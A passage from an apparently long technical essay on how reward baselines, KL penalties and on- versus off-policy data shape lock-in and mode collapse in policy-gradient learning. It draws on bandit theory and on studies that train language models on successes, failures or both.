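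The total reward lost during these waits can be large even without a shift. For two actions, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* shows that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries if the step size is below the gap. With many actions, the safe step size can be much smaller. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* reports a result by Baudry and colleagues which implies that, with ten actions and a step size above about 0.37, the loss on some problems grows at least as fast as the number of tries raised to the power 2/3. A small gap doesn't explain this loss, because the best action in these problems is at least 0.5 better than any other on a scale from 0 to 1. Baudry and colleagues conjectured that the largest safe step size is inversely proportional to the number of actions, and *Convergence and Regret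 of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a threshold that agrees with this in a continuous-time version of the problem.

### Zero too low and zero too high

A misplaced zero point makes individual updates noisier. The noise depends on the square of the distance from the best baseline, so it should not matter whether zero is too low or too high by the same amount. Chung and colleagues tested this with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. At every step they calculated the baseline that minimised the noise for the agent's current policy, then used one that was 1 lower or 1 higher. They trained 15 agents in each condition by ordinary policy gradient, with a step size of 0.05.

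With the low baseline, which makes more rewards positive, the agents quickly began choosing one action almost every time, and some of them chose the action worth 0.7. With the high baseline, the updates were just as noisy, but the agents kept trying different actions for longer and all 15 ended up on the best one. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal, because a low baseline strengthens whatever the agent has just done. They call the second non-committal, because a high baseline makes the agent more likely to try something else. Non-committal learning can be slower, but the agent is less likely to get stuck on a worse action.

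Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer task, where an agent moved around a grid divided into four rooms. Two rooms next to the starting room contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1, or about 0.87 after discounting for the longer journey. Averaged over 100 runs, agents with low baselines tended to get stuck on the nearer goals. The best baseline was 0.5, which is above most of the returns but below the return from the best goal. They couldn't match the noise across baselines here, so the three-action experiment is better evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation.

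For the natural policy gradient, they also prove that the baseline with the least noisy updates can be worse than one with noisier updates. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the least noisy baseline can fall below 0.7. Trying the second action then makes the agent more likely to choose it again, and the agent may never stop choosing it. A baseline of 0.85 gives noisier updates, but only the best action earns more than that, so trying any other action makes the agent more likely to choose the best one.

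Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extend the analysis to any number of actions and add the case where zero is too high. Together, these results give three outcomes for the natural policy gradient with a constant step size:

| Baseline | Rewards after subtracting it | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, 1.7, 1 | The agent can lock in on any of the three actions |
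| 0.85 | 0.15, −0.15, −0.85 | The agent always settles on the best action |
| 1.5 | −0.5, −0.8, −1.5 | The agent never settles |

The animal that kept or dropped its activities according to their sign behaved in much the same way, but without learning. These agents learn, and the zero point still determines where they end up, even though their average update is identical in all three rows.

### Speed against certainty

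Mei and colleagues measure how readily a rule locks in to one action by its committal rate, which is how quickly the total probability of the other actions would shrink if the agent tried that action forever. If that probability falls like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it falls like 1/t², the rate is 2, and if it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of 1, while the natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate. Linear reward-inaction with a constant step size also has an infinite rate, because each rewarded try removes a fixed fraction of the other actions' remaining probability.

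They prove that an agent can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition isn't enough by itself, because an agent that never learns anything has a committal rate of 0, and so does the one that never settles because its baseline is too high.

This creates a trade-off between reliably finding the best action and converging quickly. Mei and colleagues prove that a rule can't both be certain to find the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t if it commits as fast to some worse action as to the best one, and if trying the best action never makes the rule less likely to choose it again. The proof assumes that every reward is positive and that each action always earns the same amount, so it applies directly to the agent that reinforces everything it tries. A learner could escape the trade-off with a baseline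 between the best reward and the second best, but to choose one it would need to know roughly what those rewards are, which it is still trying to learn.

A programmer can also avoid the problem by training several agents and keeping the best. If 45% of agents lock in on a worse action, the chance that all ten in a group do so is about 0.03%. Mei and colleagues suggest that this kind of lock-in helps explain why popular training methods related to the natural policy gradient give such different results from one random start to another. That explanation is less certain than the theorem, because these methods usually subtract a baseline that tracks the agent's performance, and the analysis of their failures leaves out that baseline.

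### A zero point that follows the agent

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* examines such a baseline. At each step, the learner subtracts its current policy's average reward from the reward it receives. Suppose X, Y and Z give rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the policy chooses them 0.5%, 98% and 1.5% of the time. The average reward is 1.99, so trying Y counts as 0.01 instead of 2 and strengthens Y only one two-hundredth as much. As Y takes over, the average approaches Y's reward and the effect of each further try shrinks towards zero.

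Subtracting the average reward as a baseline reduces the committal rate of the natural policy gradient from infinity to 1, and Mei, Chung and colleagues prove that the agent then reaches the best action with certainty. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer has any effect, because the average shifts by the same amount. The baseline works by weakening the effect of repeatedly trying the same action, not by reducing noise. With or without it, the variance of the updates grows without limit as some action's probability approaches zero.

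The proof assumes that the learner knows its true average reward. When rewards vary at random, the proof also requires a step size that depends on the true average reward of the action just tried. A real agent would have to estimate both averages, and Mei, Chung and colleagues do not determine what happens when it does.

An agent that is certain to settle on the best action can still take a long time to do so. In one simulation, an agent had 20 actions, the best worth about 0.97 on average and the second best about 0.95. Any single reward for the best action was either about −2 or about 4. The agent started with an 88% chance of choosing the second best, and its expected reward stayed close to 0.95 for about eight million tries before it moved to the best action.

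The agent can also avoid lock-in by choosing some of its actions independently of its policy. If it picks randomly between X and Y 10% of the time, it always has at least a 5% chance of trying X, however strongly its scores favour Y. Chung and colleagues prove that, if the agent corrects for the difference between what it tries and what its policy would choose, the natural policy gradient converges to the better action for any finite baseline. The agent can explore less over time, as long as the chance of trying each action falls more slowly than 1/√t. The zero point then affects only how fast the agent learns, as the commenter claimed. But if the agent keeps choosing at random 10% of the time, it will still choose Y in at least 5% of its tries, even after its policy has settled completely on X.

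## When a small preference stops short of taking over

A slight preference becomes almost exclusive only if the agent keeps adding the same small difference to its scores and nothing pulls the scores back together. The growth equations for two actions assume both conditions. If either fails, the agent may settle on a mixture of actions or never settle.

The simplest case is an agent that has stopped learning. If it chooses X 51% of the time and Y 49%, X's score is 0.04 higher than Y's. Over a million choices, the agent does X about 20,000 more times than Y, so it does "more of X on net", as the commenter on Ngo's note put it, but X's share stays at 51%. If the agent instead added 0.04 to X's lead every round, X's share would reach 99% after about 115 rounds.

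### A pull towards the starting policy

Programmers who train a language model by reinforcement usually start with a model that already writes well, and they don't want the training to ruin it. They often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the agent maximises

average reward − w × average of log(current share / starting share)

Both averages weight each action by its current share. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away. The penalty weight, w, sets how much the divergence matters compared with reward.

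To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from Y to X. For each unit of probability, the agent gains the gap, D, in reward and pays w times the amount by which X's lead has grown since the start. It should keep going until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

X's lead = starting lead + D / w

With any number of actions, the same reasoning makes each share proportional to

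starting share × exp(reward / w)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. The quantity the agent maximises equals a constant minus w times the KL divergence of its policy from this one, so it is largest when the two policies are identical.

During learning, the penalty holds X back more as X's lead grows. It replaces D in the growth equation for the lead with D minus w times the growth in the lead so far, so the lead stops growing once it has risen by D/w. The table shows where X ends up when its gap over Y is 0.1.

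| Penalty weight | X's final share, starting from 50% | X's final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Adding the same constant k to every reward still does not change the final shares. It multiplies every term by exp(k/w), and this factor cancels when we divide each term by the total to get its share. The commenter is therefore right about this agent too, except that X does not necessarily take over.

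If X starts far behind, it may never take the lead. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculated the KL penalty weight at which the better of two options overtakes the more familiar one. In their example, the rewards were 1 and 0.75, and the starting policy chose the better option only about 15% as often as the other. The calculated crossover was at a weight of 0.132, and in their simulation the agent's preference switched somewhere between weights of 0.15 and 0.10.

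### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Mode collapse happens when a model that could give many good answers ends up giving only one or a few. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because any action with a nonzero starting share keeps a nonzero share. *ProteinZero* (2025), which is about models that design proteins, starts with an agent that does only one thing and considers moving a tiny share e to something else. The move lowers the reward by e times the gap in reward, but lowers the penalty by roughly w × e × log(1/e). Since log(1/e) grows without limit as e shrinks, a small enough move always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward.

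Both proofs are correct, but a nonzero share can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with a penalty weight of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally familiar answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice an agent will never try the other one. An entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading out its choices, has the same problem because it is equivalent to this penalty with an even starting policy.

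Experiments also suggest that the usual penalty is too weak to stop collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), language models learned from rewards based on their own certainty, and a penalty weight of 0.005 delayed collapse but did not prevent it. At the other extreme, *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a weight of 1 discourages every change, good or bad. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable, but may hold back a weak one.

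Researchers disagree about whether the form of the penalty causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues think it does, because the usual version averages over what the agent does now and so penalizes it only lightly for giving up something it used to do. An alternative averages over what the starting policy would do, and becomes very large if the agent abandons one of its old options. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both versions can produce either a mixture or a collapse, and that the weight and the rewards matter more. Judging by their formulas, both sides seem partly right. With equal starting shares, a reward gap of 0.1 and a weight of 0.001, X still takes over under the alternative penalty, with 99.5% of choices, but the agent tries Y 0.5% of the time instead of never.

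A real model also can't represent every possible policy, so it may have to choose between imperfect ones. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. By his formula, the agent prefers the repetitive policy once the weight falls below about 0.064, even though all three correct answers earn the same reward.

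GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model to answer with either 1 or 2, at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. But across a range of penalty weights, all runs but one collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation. The policy gradient multiplies each action's average update by that action's probability, so a slightly more common action gains more, even from an equal reward. But if every action earns the same reward, none is better than average, and by their own equation the average update is zero. Their claim that collapse is inevitable whether or not the rewards are equal is therefore too strong.

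However, their argument does work if there is also a worse option. Suppose X and Y both earn 1 and Z earns 0, with starting shares of 50%, 40% and 10% and a step size of 0.1. While Z has any share left, X and Y are both better than average, and X gains more because it is more common. After about 1,900 average updates, X has 66% and Y 33%. After about 180,000, X has 91% and Y 9%. So X can take over from an equally good rival just because it started ahead. In the test with 1s and 2s, wrongly formatted answers may have had the same effect as Z. This can't explain the runs that ended on 2, which were presumably due more to luck.

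To keep both answers, GX-Chen and colleagues gave extra reward to good answers that the starting model rarely produced, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. Their method treats every answer above a chosen threshold as equally good, so it avoids collapse partly by removing small differences in their rewards.

### Adding each reward only once

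An agent can also end up with a mixture if it stops adding to an action's score once it has learned what reward to expect from that action. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) proposes a rule that does this. If pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11, the usual rule pushes the agent towards choosing cookies 100% of the time, while the proposed rule settles at 73% cookies and 27% pizza.

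They illustrate the difference with a language model that completes the phrase "We had a". It earns a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", and is equally likely to choose either at first. The usual rule subtracts from each reward an estimate of how well the model is doing overall, which in this example is the last reward it received. The changed rule instead subtracts its estimate of the reward for the word it just chose. All estimates start at zero.

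| Try | Word chosen | Push, usual rule | Share of "wedding" | Push, changed rule | Share of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 73% | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% | +0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Under the usual rule, the lead of "wedding" grows without limit because each switch between the words adds another 0.5 to it. The agent has nothing more to learn under the changed rule once it has added each reward to a score, which it does only once.

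This also works when the agent updates its estimates gradually. Suppose each try moves the estimate a fraction r of the way towards the reward. The score changes by the reward minus the estimate, so its total change is always the total change in the estimate divided by r. As long as the estimate stays within limits, the score does too.

The final shares are proportional to starting share × exp(reward / r), so r has the same effect as the penalty weight. Cookies end up with 73% when r is 1 and 99.995% when r is 0.1. The changed rule stops the preference from growing forever, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced mixture.

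Turner and Einhorn note that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change where their rule ends up, but suggest that higher rewards might cause a temporary collapse. In the pizza example, if the agent tries pizza first, pizza's score rises by 10 and the share of cookies falls to 0.0045%, so the agent needs about 22,000 more tries on average to discover cookies. If we subtract 10 from both rewards, trying pizza first changes nothing.

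Einhorn tested the rule on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. A small neural network played against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and the network learned it almost immediately with the usual rule. With the changed rule, it alternated most of the time at first and then drifted back towards a mixture. The results varied between trials and depended on details of the algorithm, and after 10,000 rounds of training it was still unclear where the network would settle. Turner and Einhorn leaned towards thinking it would settle on equal probabilities for the different strategies, which would mean that the rewards had no lasting influence.

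One commenter argued that collapse is really caused by too little exploration, not by the fluctuating estimate, which fluctuates because the agent replaces it completely after every try. Turner answered that the changed rule converges even if the agent keeps updating its estimates at the same rate. The commenter is right that collapse doesn't require fluctuations, because the growth equations use the exact average and X still takes over. But an agent that tries both actions forever will still approach 100% cookies if it maximises average reward, because average reward is highest there. Too little exploration can determine which action takes over, as it does in lock-in, but maximising reward is enough to make one of them take over.

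The commenter also objected that an agent that knows which option is best should almost always choose it. Someone choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face has no reason to keep accepting slaps. A second commenter gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for an action that could injure a coworker. With r = 1 and equal starting shares, the changed rule would make the robot take the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices, or about once every 24 days at a thousand choices a day. Turner replied to the first commenter that reward shapes how an AI makes decisions and does not have to indicate which option is best, so an AI can learn to reason correctly without endless reinforcement.

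When Turner drafted the post, he thought training on human ratings caused mode collapse in language models. By the time he published it, he had seen evidence that this training contributed less than he had believed. He still thought the analysis was correct under its assumptions.

### Rewards that fall as X becomes more common

The gap may shrink as the agent does more of X. For example, someone may slightly prefer pizza to curry but get tired of either if they eat it often. If pizza is worth 1.1 minus its share of their meals, and curry is worth 1 minus its share, then pizza is better by 0.1 at even shares. At 55% pizza, both are worth 0.55, and beyond that curry is better. A learner that responds to the current gap will settle at 55% pizza, and adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this.

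An option can take over even if its reward falls as it is chosen more often. If pizza is worth 1.1 minus 0.05 times its share of meals, and curry is always worth 1, then pizza is still worth 1.05 when the learner eats nothing else, so it takes over. The learner keeps eating both only if each one would be worth less than the other when eaten at every meal.

Sinha and colleagues use this effect deliberately by dividing each reward by the action's current share. A common action then earns less per try, which makes up for the agent trying it more often. The shares settle in proportion to the original rewards, provided none is negative. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, the ordinary method ended up visiting one almost exclusively, while the adjusted method visited all four.

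With this rule, adding the same constant to both rewards does change where the agent ends up. If X's reward is 1.1 and the other action's is 1, X gets 52.4%. Adding 10 to both gives X 50.2%, and subtracting 0.9 from both gives it 66.7%, although the gap between the rewards is still 0.1. The commenter's argument fails here because the agent divides by the action's share, so a constant contributes the same average amount to every action instead of cancelling.

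### Games in which the better action keeps changing

An opponent can also prevent any action from taking over. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) notes that the only equilibrium in this game is for both players to show heads half the time.

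If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first does better with heads and learns to show heads more often. This makes tails better for the second player, who shifts toward tails, and then tails become better for the first player too. When both learn by the replicator equation, the cycle repeats forever. For example, if the first player starts at 90% heads and the second at 50%, each player's share of heads keeps swinging between 90% and 10%.

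*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) explains that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players circle an equilibrium that uses every action, staying at a constant KL divergence from it. Their average behaviour still converges to the equilibrium, as *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) shows for a broader class of games. Someone who briefly watched a player choose between heads and tails might therefore think heads were taking over, even though the player chooses both about equally often over the whole game.

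Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that if some equilibrium of a zero-sum evolutionary game uses all the strategies, play that starts almost anywhere keeps returning close to where it began. Otherwise, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. These results describe smooth motion, but a learner that takes steps of a fixed size overshoots slightly on each turn. Its swings grow wider, and each action comes closer to taking over before the other replaces it.

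### Options the agent can't undo

An irreversible option can take over even if the agent rarely chooses it. A commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post gave the example of breaking your leg to see what happens, which might leave you unable to try anything else. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking such an option at each step, there is a 95% chance that it will have taken it within 3,000 steps. From then on, the option determines everything the agent does, even though its probability under the policy was never above 0.1%.

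The agent can avoid the option forever only if its chance of taking it falls quickly enough. If the chance is 1/t² at step t, starting from t = 2, the probability of never taking it is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

If the chance is 1/t, the agent is certain to take the option eventually. The same test determines whether an agent can settle permanently on a worse action, but here the agent does better by never trying the alternative.

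Several properties that help an agent find the best action become dangerous when an action is irreversible. With two actions, an agent trained by the ordinary policy gradient always returns to the one it has neglected, so it will eventually take an irreversible option however bad it is. If the agent picks at random between the two 10% of the time, it has at least a 95% chance of taking the irreversible one within 59 choices. A penalty that holds the agent near its starting policy only delays this. If two options start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the agent still chooses the worse one 0.0045% of the time, which gives it a 95% chance of doing so at least once in about 66,000 choices.

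An agent that strengthens everything it tries may be safer in this situation. A rule that can lock in to one action, such as the natural policy gradient without a baseline, has some chance of never taking the irreversible option, and higher rewards for the other action increase that chance. But this protection depends on what the agent happens to try first, and lock-in can equally keep the agent from trying a better option.

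## Evidence from language models trained on successes, failures or both

Language models offer a test of the sceptic's objection about large worlds. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so the model tries only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions during training.

In one common kind of training, the model writes several answers to a question and a program checks each one. We could score right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, so that the model learns only from its successes, or score right answers 0 and wrong ones −1, so that it learns only from its failures. The two schemes differ only by a constant, so plain on-policy policy gradient gives the same average update under both, as it did for the agent with one right action among a thousand.

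### Successes only and failures only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of learning in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two Qwen models, with about 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers per problem. The success-only condition used only the right answers, each with a reward of 1, and the failure-only condition used only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

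They also trained models with GRPO, a popular method that learns from both right and wrong answers. It subtracts the average reward for each question, so right answers end up above zero and wrong answers below. They then tested the models on new MATH problems and two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table gives the larger model's results. "One try" is the percentage of problems it solves in one attempt, and "256 tries" is the percentage it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

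| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, one try | AIME, 256 tries | AMC, one try | AMC, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Success-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Failure-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

With one try, success-only and failure-only training score within two points of each other on every test, and neither is consistently better. With 256 tries, failure-only training scores highest on all three tests, followed by GRPO and then success-only training, which is the order we get by raising the zero point. On MATH, the success-only model fails to solve 8.8% of the problems in 256 tries, compared with 3.1% for the failure-only model. The differences on AIME are less reliable because it has only 30 problems, so ten percentage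 points is a difference of three problems.

The result was starker for the smaller model. It can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues turned this mode off for both training and testing. Failure-only training raised its one-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Success-only training didn't improve it, and made it clearly worse on MATH and AMC.

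### Why luck reduces variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the loss of variety by the effect of a single try. Rewarding a right answer lowers the scores of all other answers, including right ones. Punishing a wrong answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current shares, so it keeps the model's existing preferences among them.

This description is accurate but can't be the whole explanation, because the difference disappears in the average. Suppose a model gives right answer A 50% of the time, right answer B 20% of the time, and wrong answer C 30% of the time. With a step size of 1, the scores change as follows.

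| Training | Answer tried | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only | A (50% of tries) | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Success-only | B (20% of tries) | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Failure-only | C (30% of tries) | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Average for either | | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.21 |

Success-only training lowers B whenever the model tries A, but makes up for this when the model tries B. A's lead over B grows by an average of 0.09 per try in both conditions, but luck plays a larger role under success-only training, where the lead's variance is about 30 times as large.

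The difference matters more as the model improves. Once C has almost disappeared, failure-only training changes almost nothing. Success-only training keeps strengthening whichever right answer the model happens to write, so A's lead keeps rising and falling at random, and it changes more slowly the further it is from zero. The model therefore spends most of its time strongly favouring one of two equally good answers. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern with three actions, where a low baseline made agents commit early and a high one kept them trying alternatives.

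Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The spread of the model's choices fell quickly under success-only training and stayed close to its original level under failure-only training.

### More than a constant

Their two conditions are not an exact shift of each other, however, because their loss divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, T. In the success-only condition, a right answer in effect earns 1/T and a wrong one 0. In the failure-only condition, they earn 0 and −1/T. The two schemes therefore differ by 1/T, which is larger for short answers.

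Dividing the reward by the answer's length can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a model can guess in 10 tokens and be right 20% of the time, or reason for 500 tokens and be right 90% of the time. Under success-only training, guessing earns an average of 0.02 and reasoning earns 0.0018, about eleven times less. Under failure-only training, reasoning earns −0.0002, but 10,000 tokens of nonsense that always end in a wrong answer earn −0.0001, which is better. These are extreme cases, and a model that starts out reasoning well may never drift towards guessing or nonsense. But the length division affects training from the first update, even if every answer comes from the current policy.

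During training, the model answers 1,024 questions at a time, and the program updates it on 256 at a time. If both numbers count questions, each batch provides four updates, and the last uses answers from a policy three updates old. The loss uses weights to correct for this, but it stops pushing on a token once the token's probability has moved 20% in the rewarded direction. Under success-only training, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. This could also reduce variety, but the limit has no effect on the first update from each batch and probably little on the next three, because the steps are small.

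The steps could also differ in size. If the program averages over only the answers it keeps, the failure-only update is nine times as large as the success-only update for questions the model gets right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues used no penalty for departing from the starting policy in either condition, and gave both the same small bonus for spreading out choices, so neither of these breaks the equivalence. They also did not subtract the average reward, because every remaining answer in a condition had the same reward and subtracting the average would have reduced them all to 0. If they had kept all the answers and subtracted the average for each question, as programmers usually do, the shift would have had no effect.

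### Later tests on other models

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three models, training for up to 5,000 steps, and found the same difference in variety. They used another language model to judge how often the answers to 60 competition problems followed a new line of reasoning. Between steps 25 and 100, this rate rose from 25% to 38% under failure-only training and fell from 18% to 10% under success-only training.

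But the success of failure-only training did not carry over. Success-only and failure-only training each improved a maths model like the larger one in the earlier study, but less than training on both kinds of answer. Each harmed a model that had already learned to reason from another model's solutions. On the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, success-only training shortened the answers until the model guessed the result without any working, and failure-only training eventually made it produce garbled text in a mixture of languages and symbols.

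Tang and colleagues attribute the short answers to positive rewards favouring the most efficient path, and the garbled text to punishment repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. If they divide their loss by length, as Zhu and colleagues do, that division would also push the model towards these two failures. The failures would then be stronger evidence about the effects of length than about those of reward and punishment.

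The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues also report that failure-only training gets worse after several hundred steps, and they found that rewarding right answers with 0.1 and wrong ones with −1 avoided the decline. This scheme equals the 1-and-0 scheme multiplied by 1.1, minus 1, so it is almost the same as failure-only training. The difference is that right answers get slightly more than zero, which gives the model a small push towards them to offset any accidental damage. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the version with the 0.1 reward beat GRPO on average for all three models, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

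Failure-only training may also suit questions with a single checkable answer. *EAPO* (2026) reports a test on open-ended questions. Another language model rated the answers 0.783 after success-only training and 0.544 after failure-only training, but failure-only training did better on automatic measures of relevance and of overlap with a reference answer.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) draws a much broader lesson from Zhu and colleagues' result. It argues that specifying what to avoid is more efficient because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers are continuous and depend on context. This seems wrong for Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because a maths problem usually has one right answer and unlimited wrong ones, and a program that marks the failures also marks the successes. The experiment shows that a model which often answers correctly can improve by losing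 its wrong answers, but not that negative feedback contains better information.

### Learning from an older policy's answers

The zero point has a larger effect when the answers come from a different policy, because the constant then no longer cancels. The imitation effect described earlier, hk(q − p), can be turned into a full account of where such a learner ends up. Suppose an action has a share of p under the current policy, makes up a fraction q of the record, and earns a reward of r. Let R be the average reward in the record and V the baseline. Trying the action moves its score by h(r − V)(1 − p), and trying any other action lowers its score by hp times that action's reward minus V. Averaged over the record, its score changes by

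h × [q(r − V) − p(R − V)]

which we can rearrange as

h × [q(r − R) + (R − V)(q − p)]

The baseline appears only in the last term. When training is on-policy, q equals p and that term is zero. When training is off-policy, a baseline below R pulls each share towards its share in the record, much like the penalty that keeps a model near its starting policy. A baseline above R pushes the shares away from the record, and the push gets stronger as they move further away.

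Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where this leads if each action has its own score and the agent follows the average update. If V is below R, the agent settles on a policy that depends on V but not on where the agent started, and that does at least as well as the record. When V is no higher than any of the rewards, each final share is

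q(r − V) / (R − V)

If V is higher than some of the rewards, the agent drops some actions altogether. When V reaches R, it usually drops all but one. Above R, the remaining action depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the record's average.

Suppose X, Y and Z have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and make up 5%, 65% and 30% of the choices in a record. The average reward, R, is then 1.75. The agent learns from this record until its policy settles, makes a new record with that policy, and repeats the process.

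| Baseline (V) | Shares of X, Y, Z after one round | Rounds until X reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.5%, 66.4%, 28.1% | 90 |
| 0 | 8.6%, 74.3%, 17.1% | 18 |
| 1 | 13.3%, 86.7%, 0% | 11 |
| 1.6 | 0%, 100%, 0% | Never |

The differences in reward are the same in every row. With a very low baseline, the agent mostly copies the record and improves slowly. A higher baseline speeds up improvement, but at 1.6 the agent drops X in the first round because X is rare in the record, and no later record contains it. The average reward still rises from 1.75 in the record to 2, but it can never reach 3. Arnal and colleagues prove that there is always a cutoff, 1.5 in this example, below which repeated rounds lead to the best action. If the baseline is between the cutoff and R, they lead to a worse one.

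The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 actions and recorded data with an average reward of about 0.54. When the baseline was just below that average, the agent's final policy still used many actions. When the baseline was at or above the average, the agent chose a single action that was not the best, and further rounds never corrected this.

### A small shift that ruins training

Arnal and colleagues then trained two language models on MATH, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The answers came from a copy of each model that they replaced only every 250 steps, far less often than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. For each question, the baseline was the average reward of eight answers plus an adjustment between −0.5 and +0.3.

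With negative adjustments, accuracy on the training problems improved, usually more so the closer the adjustment was to zero. With an adjustment of zero or more, accuracy on both training and test problems eventually collapsed, and it did so sooner with higher adjustments. In further tests of the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, all seven runs with an adjustment of 0 collapsed, while the seven at −0.1 were more stable. The rewards for right and wrong answers differed by 2, so a shift of a twentieth of that difference was enough to make training more stable.

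This is the clearest evidence against the commenter's claim that small shifts affect only the speed of learning, but it applies to learners whose data come from an older policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both describe learning with a lower baseline as ordinary learning plus imitation of the policy that generated the answers. On that description, Arnal and colleagues' shift works because it adds imitation as a second goal.

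An independent test gave a more mixed result. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the method with GRPO on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using older answers. The method, which uses a lower baseline, averaged 48.4% over seven sets of problems, against 46.4% for GRPO. It did better on four of the sets but worse on AMC and both years of AIME. The two methods also correct for old answers differently, so the baseline may not explain all of the differences in their scores.

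Zhu and colleagues recommend learning more from failures, and Arnal and colleagues recommend learning more from successes. They can both be right, because Zhu's models learn from recent answers and Arnal's from much older ones. When a model learns from its own recent answers, punishing a wrong answer makes it rarer, so the punishment fades. Training on old answers keeps punishing a wrong answer after the model has stopped giving it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this drives the scores of wrong answers down without limit and eventually damages the model, unless something restrains this effect.

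### Where the probability goes

Punishing an answer that a model would hardly ever give also affects its other answers. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) discusses it as a general hazard of training that makes answers less likely. The softmax alone can produce it. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and we punish one of them once with a reward of −1 and a step size of 1.

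| Answer | Share before | After punishing the 1% answer | After punishing the 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

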